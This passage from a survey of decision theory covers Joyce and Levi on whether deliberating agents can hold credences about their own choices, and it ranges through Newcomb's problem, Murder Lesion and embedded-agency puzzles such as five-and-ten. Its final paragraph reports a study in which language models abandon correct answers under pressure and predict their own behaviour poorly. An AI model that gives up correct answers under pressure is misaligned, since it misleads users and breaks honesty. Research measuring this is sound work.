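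Joyce was unsure how far the freedom extends. In one version of the wine case, a fancy for red is a sign of being prone to headaches. On the figures used there, a diner whose credence in ordering the red is 0.5 thinks she is 75% likely to order it if she is headache-prone and about 44% likely if she is not. In the 2009 talk, Joyce described two ways for her to update as the red comes to look better. Under "free" updating, she lets her credence in ordering it rise as high as it will go and revises the 75% and 44% to fit. Under "constrained" updating, she keeps those two figures because they describe how her constitution affects her choices, so her credence in ordering the red has to stay between them. Joyce leaned towards the constrained method for the example he was discussing, though he had no principled argument against the free one. A person who uses the constrained method still takes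 her earlier evidence into account, so his 2007 thesis seems too strong for such cases.

Vavova's reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and prediction*, defends the more modest view that deliberation complicates prediction without making it impossible. She takes her main example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. A woman who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. In a second version, she would certainly do the training, but she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which has a 30% chance of happening. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the woman herself should not treat them alike, because keeping up the training, unlike winning the lottery, is up to her. If she treats her persistence as a matter of luck, she makes a factual mistake and may cause herself to fail.

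Vavova doesn't conclude that the woman should have no credence about whether she will run. The woman can learn from the 30% figure that training is hard and that she should plan for it, just as smokers do better if they arrange support before quitting. Vavova suggests that the woman might be more confident than the statistics warrant, or might hold the 30% estimate less firmly than she would in the lottery case, but doesn't work out the details. Vavova also says that the problem arises for difficult actions, not for choosing a wine.

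Joyce's distinction between an act (A) and the decision to perform it (dA) describes the marathon case well. The woman can be certain that she is deciding to run and only 30% confident that she will, because Efficacy fails. Between the decision and the race, she must choose many times whether to go out and train. By Joyce's footnote, evidential autonomy does not cover those later choices, so she should take her record at face value. Vavova would disagree, but their disagreement is about how a person should regard her future choices, which Levi's ban does not cover.

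### Do Joyce and Levi disagree only about words?

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi agree much more than Joyce thought. Suppose the diner is leaning towards the red but hasn't decided. Joyce describes her as having a partial belief that she will decide on the red. On Ramsey's view, she has a partial intention, and she comes to believe that she will order the red only once she has formed the intention. Liu and Price think Levi used "predict" for beliefs based on ordinary evidence, and he would hardly have denied that people form intentions. Joyce also holds that ordinary evidence need not govern the diner's beliefs about her present choice, so on this reading his evidential autonomy is the same thesis as Levi's.

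They trace both theses to what Richard Moran, in a 2001 book on self-knowledge, calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. Moran thinks the same is true of action. When the diner asks herself what she is going to order, she thinks about the wines rather than her habits, and she learns what she will do by deciding.

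In their companion paper, Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. The second question is odd because, while he is answering the first, he can only hear the second as a repeat of it. Liu and Price infer that Joyce put his thesis too weakly when he said that an agent *may* set aside evidence about what she will do. In their view, she has stopped treating what she will do as a question of evidence at all. They also use this to explain why "I will probably do it, so I should" is bad reasoning. Her reasons produce her belief about what she will do, so she can't use that belief as one of them.

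Liu and Price also answer Hájek's complaint that credences would have to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence over lunch and is still thinking it through. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and there is no new figure yet. Such gaps are common when people take time to change their minds.

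Hájek thinks the diner should be better placed than anyone to predict her choice. She knows everything an onlooker could know about her past orders, and she can also notice a slight inclination towards the red that nobody else can detect. Liu and Price reply that deciding gives her a special way of knowing what she will do, and that she can't use the onlooker's way at the same time. This is plausible for a choice that takes a second, but less so for one that takes weeks. Hájek describes someone choosing between two university jobs when one dean raises the salary by $10,000. This person can surely notice that she has become more likely to accept that offer, and go on deliberating.

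Liu and Price can allow for this, because they accept that a person may have credences about her choice that come from earlier, tentative deliberation. But Levi bans any credences about her choice until she has decided. Liu and Price therefore defend a weaker claim than Levi did, and Joyce and Levi disagree about more than what to call an intention.

Fernandes identifies another difference between Joyce and Levi that is not merely verbal. Suppose Tamsin is certain, on reliable evidence, that she will go to bed. On Joyce's view, she can still sensibly deliberate about whether to go, because she can be free even when she knows what she will do. On Levi's view, staying up is no longer an option for her, so she has nothing left to deliberate about.

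## What difference does self-prediction make in Newcomb's problem and for artificial agents?

In Newcomb's problem, a person's choice is strong evidence about what is already in the opaque box, so her credence about what she will choose affects how much money she expects to find there. On the causal formula, though, that credence doesn't affect which choice is better.

Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable, meaning that whichever choice she makes, it is 99% likely that he predicted it. If q is her credence that she will take only the opaque box, her credence that it holds the million is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). Counting value in dollars, the causal values are:

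| Credence in taking one box | Credence that the million is there | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | $19,800 | $20,800 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9802 | $980,200 | $981,200 |

Both values rise by $960,400 from the top row to the bottom, but taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Someone with no credence about her own acts can see this too, because the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there. In his 2009 talk, Joyce says that evidence about one's own acts is irrelevant to a decision when it does not discriminate between the acts' causal consequences. Here, such evidence changes only how much the agent expects to find in a box she will open either way.

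The evidential values do not depend on q. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The two theories disagree about what she should do, however likely she thinks she is to take one box.

### Is Newcomb's problem a decision at all?

In his 2007 paper, Levi describes the predictor's reliability as the probability that someone makes a choice given that the predictor predicted it. The evidential formula uses the reverse, the probability of the prediction given the choice. To calculate that, the chooser needs a credence about what was predicted, which implies an act credence, a credence about what she will choose. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable. If she thinks it 50% likely that he predicted one box, she must think it 50% likely that she will take one box, and the million is 99% likely given that she does. If she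 thinks it only 1% likely that he predicted one box, her credence that she will take one box must be 1.98%, and the million is only 50% likely given that she does. Since Levi bans act credences, he concludes that such predicaments "are not proper decision problems".

This argument depends on how one states the predictor's reliability. If the problem gives the probability of each prediction given each choice, as in the table above, the evidential values follow without any act credences. Levi accepts theories that use only the probabilities of consequences given acts, and such a theory favours taking one box. A causal decision theorist can still recommend taking both. Under Levi's ban she may be unable to assign a value to either act, but she knows that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The theories can therefore conflict even if Levi is right about act credences.

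Richard Jeffrey, the evidential decision theorist, came to dismiss the problem for a different reason. He first tried to handle it with ratifiability, the requirement that an act should still look best when one supposes that one has finally chosen it. He later argued that people who face Newcomb's problem have so much evidence linking their acts to states of the world that they can't regard their choices as causes of the outcomes, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely.

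In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006, usually dated 2007), Joyce replies that Jeffrey overlooked how closely a person's beliefs about her immediate acts are tied to the causes of those acts. By deciding, she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. Suppose she sees a note showing that the predictor expected her to take one box. The note is good evidence that she will take one box, but if she then decides to take both, her decision is better evidence, and she can conclude that the predictor has made one of his rare mistakes.

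The same reply applies to Levi. Even if the stated probabilities imply an act credence, they describe the agent's beliefs before she decides, and she is free to change those beliefs by deciding. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to evidential decision theory. His reply to Jeffrey relies on evidential autonomy, the thesis that a deliberating agent may set aside earlier evidence about what she will do. This thesis is more plausible in Newcomb problems than in cases where the state of the world influences the choice, because the prediction does not cause the choice it predicts.

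### A case where act credences matter

In the 2009 talk, Joyce discusses Murder Lesion, one of several supposed counterexamples to causal decision theory that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. An assassin aims a gun at King Alfred. Killing him would bring a golden age, worth 10 to her. If she shoots and misses, he will have her tortured, which is worth −10. Not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss, but it also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot. The assassin knows all this, and that 30% of people in her position have the lesion.

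Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, which is better than refraining. But shooting would be evidence that she has the lesion. Of 100 people like her, 21 with the lesion and 7 without it shoot, so three quarters of those who shoot will miss. Egan argues that causal decision theory requires her to shoot and that only refraining is rational. Joyce rejects both claims.

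The value of 4 assumes that she is only 28% likely to shoot, as people in her position are on average. Once she sees that she prefers shooting, and expects to act on her preferences, that figure is too low. As she raises it, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion, and the value of shooting falls. How quickly it falls depends on how she updates:

| Credence in having the lesion | Value of shooting | Credence in shooting, free updating | Credence in shooting, constrained updating |
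|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | −2 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

Free updating holds fixed how common the lesion is among people who shoot (75%) and people who refrain (12.5%), while constrained updating holds fixed how often people shoot with the lesion (70%) and without it (10%). Either way, the agent settles at a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion. If her credence is lower, shooting looks better and she becomes more likely to do it, while if it is higher, refraining looks better. At 0.5 she is in a deliberational equilibrium, where both acts are worth 0 and thinking further about what she is likely to do no longer changes their values.

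Joyce holds that an agent should evaluate acts by her current beliefs at every stage, but act on those evaluations only in equilibrium. Causal decision theory therefore does not require the assassin to shoot just because shooting is worth 4 at first. In equilibrium, she may rationally shoot or refrain. Under constrained updating, her credence that she will shoot is 0.40, which Joyce interprets as leaning towards refraining.

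This result is weaker than Egan wanted, since many people think shooting is plainly a mistake. It also depends on the updating rule, because under free updating she leans towards shooting. Joyce connects free updating with a libertarian view of free will, on which her condition does not limit her choice, and constrained updating with a compatibilist view, on which her condition partly causes her choice.

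### Does this fit what Joyce said in 2002?

In 2002 Joyce wrote that act credences "wash out" when one calculates expected utility. As in the headache example, they drop out of the formula but still affect the evaluation as a whole, because the assassin's credence that she will shoot influences her credence in the lesion. In the talk, Joyce criticises causal decision theorists for speaking as if information about act probabilities were always irrelevant.

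Murder Lesion also complicates Joyce's account of how people decide. In 2002, he said that a person usually makes up her mind by becoming certain of one decision. But the assassin finishes deliberating with a credence of 0.40 that she will shoot, and she still has to either shoot or not. Joyce answers that this credence is then no longer a straightforward prediction. It measures the strength of her motives, so she believes that 40% of people with her motives would shoot, but not necessarily that she is 40% likely to. She then picks one of the two acts without judging it better than the other.

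She will regret either choice. If she shoots, constrained updating raises her credence that she has the lesion to 0.875, and the value of shooting falls to −7.5. If she refrains, her credence falls to 0.25, and shooting would have been worth 5. Joyce thinks regret is no objection to a choice when every option would bring it. Tossing a coin would not help her, because the result would be unrelated to whether she has the lesion.

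Death in Damascus is a similar problem. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses the problem to argue against causal decision theory. If the man expects to stay, he wants to flee, and once he expects to flee, he wants to stay, reasoning as if Death could predict everything except his final change of mind. On a model like Joyce's, he can stop at an intermediate credence. In the version in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), deliberation ends with a 0.474 probability of fleeing, where every act has the same expected utility and is permissible. That paper singles out using a chance device to flee with exactly this probability, because it is the only choice he would not want to change once he knew he had made it.

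### Agents inside the world they model

Artificial agents raise the same question in a more practical form. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast someone playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it is trying to change. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to results, without modeling herself. The robot's action is one of the facts about its world, and other things in that world, including copies of the robot and predictions about the robot, may depend on that action. A complete model of the world therefore has to include what the robot will do.

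Standard probability theory can require an agent to be certain of what it will do. An ideal Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own program and inputs, it knows what that program will do. If it is certain that it won't do A, the usual formula for P(B|A) divides zero by zero and gives no estimate of what would happen if it did A. This is close to Levi's worry that certainty about one's choice removes the alternatives. The causal formula does not divide by P(A), but it requires credences about how outcomes depend on acts, and an agent inside the world can't observe that dependence directly.

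Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Its program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent knows its own program and knows that it will receive whatever amount it takes.

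Surprisingly, an agent that searches long enough will take the $5. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. P will then be true. The agent gets $5, and it doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.
3. The agent can prove steps 1 and 2, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
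4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. It rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, and that statement is true only because it does not take the $10.

The self-fulfilling beliefs Joyce describes are also true because the agent holds them, but they follow from what the agent finds desirable. The diner expects to order the red wine because she has already judged it better. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the agent values its options according to a proof that depends on what it will do. Joyce's rule that an act's probability should not enter into its evaluation would exclude this reasoning, but a programmer would still need a way to give the agent reliable beliefs about the act it won't perform.

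*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, suggests that an agent with several self-confirming predictions should choose the most effective one. The agent that takes the $5 can't do this, because it has already proved that the better option would leave it worse off.

One proposed remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take. This rule enforces something like the weak form of Levi's thesis. It lets the agent learn from experience what each action leads to, but that experience can still be misleading. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, might get away with it, but an employer who can read the guard's character would never hire someone with a policy of stealing.

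### Predictions that never settle

Some agents have no self-confirming prediction to choose. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, who does an act if he sees a prediction that he is less than 50% likely to do it, and otherwise does not. A machine predicts Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions, but no prediction it shows him will match what he then does. If it shows him 70%, he won't do the act, and if it lowers the figure to 0%, he will. The assassin can settle at 0.40 because the value of shooting changes gradually and passes through zero, whereas Bob's response switches abruptly at 50%.

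Askell compares this to the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. No program can do this. Similarly, no process can accurately predict every process if one of them consults the prediction and does the opposite. The argument also applies if Bob makes the predictions himself. Askell notes that Bob might be unable to defy his own prediction if he can't avoid predicting his act correctly between forming the intention and acting. Joyce could add that if believing he has decided on an act leads Bob not to do it, he violates Efficacy, the condition that an agent is sure she will do what she decides to do. That would explain why Bob does not see the act as under his control, but it would not prevent someone from writing a program that behaves this way.

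### Recent work on self-predicting agents

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They cite Joyce's 1999 book among earlier work on Newcomb-like problems, but their agents choose by evidential decision theory. In one example, two copies of the same agent repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, each caring only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts with a credence α that the other is an identical copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a range of possible policies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn from this range would always defect against a defector. Meulemans and colleagues show that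 if

α > m / (1 + m),

the agents eventually cooperate forever. Otherwise they always defect. If m is 0.25, for instance, α must be greater than 0.2. Each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies, and once this is more likely than not, cooperating is good enough evidence that the other will cooperate. An agent using Joyce's formula would defect in every round, because defecting always pays 1 more, whatever the other does.

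These agents have act credences, which Levi's strong thesis forbids, but the theory requires them to give every action a probability above zero. Otherwise they would have to divide by zero, the problem Demski and Garrabrant describe. An agent that plans fully ignores its prediction of its present action and compares what would follow from each possible action. A simpler version looks one step ahead and uses the self-model to predict its later actions, a kind of prediction Levi allowed.

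An agent can also become worse at predicting the world when it includes its own actions in its predictions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and favours simple ones. The variant uses a single model to predict both its actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action, the probability that the variant gives to the correct observations falls towards zero for some sequences of actions. They chose those sequences to make the predictions fail, and the agent might never produce them itself. They also show that a standard correction to the probabilities lets the model learn any deterministic environment.

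A more basic difficulty is that current language models predict themselves poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, such as how often they abandoned a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but asking them about AI agents in general did about as well, at 0.28. Hájek expected a person to predict her own choice better than an onlooker could. These models show no such advantage, though they were predicting rates of behaviour and not a choice they were in the middle of making. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the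 model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.
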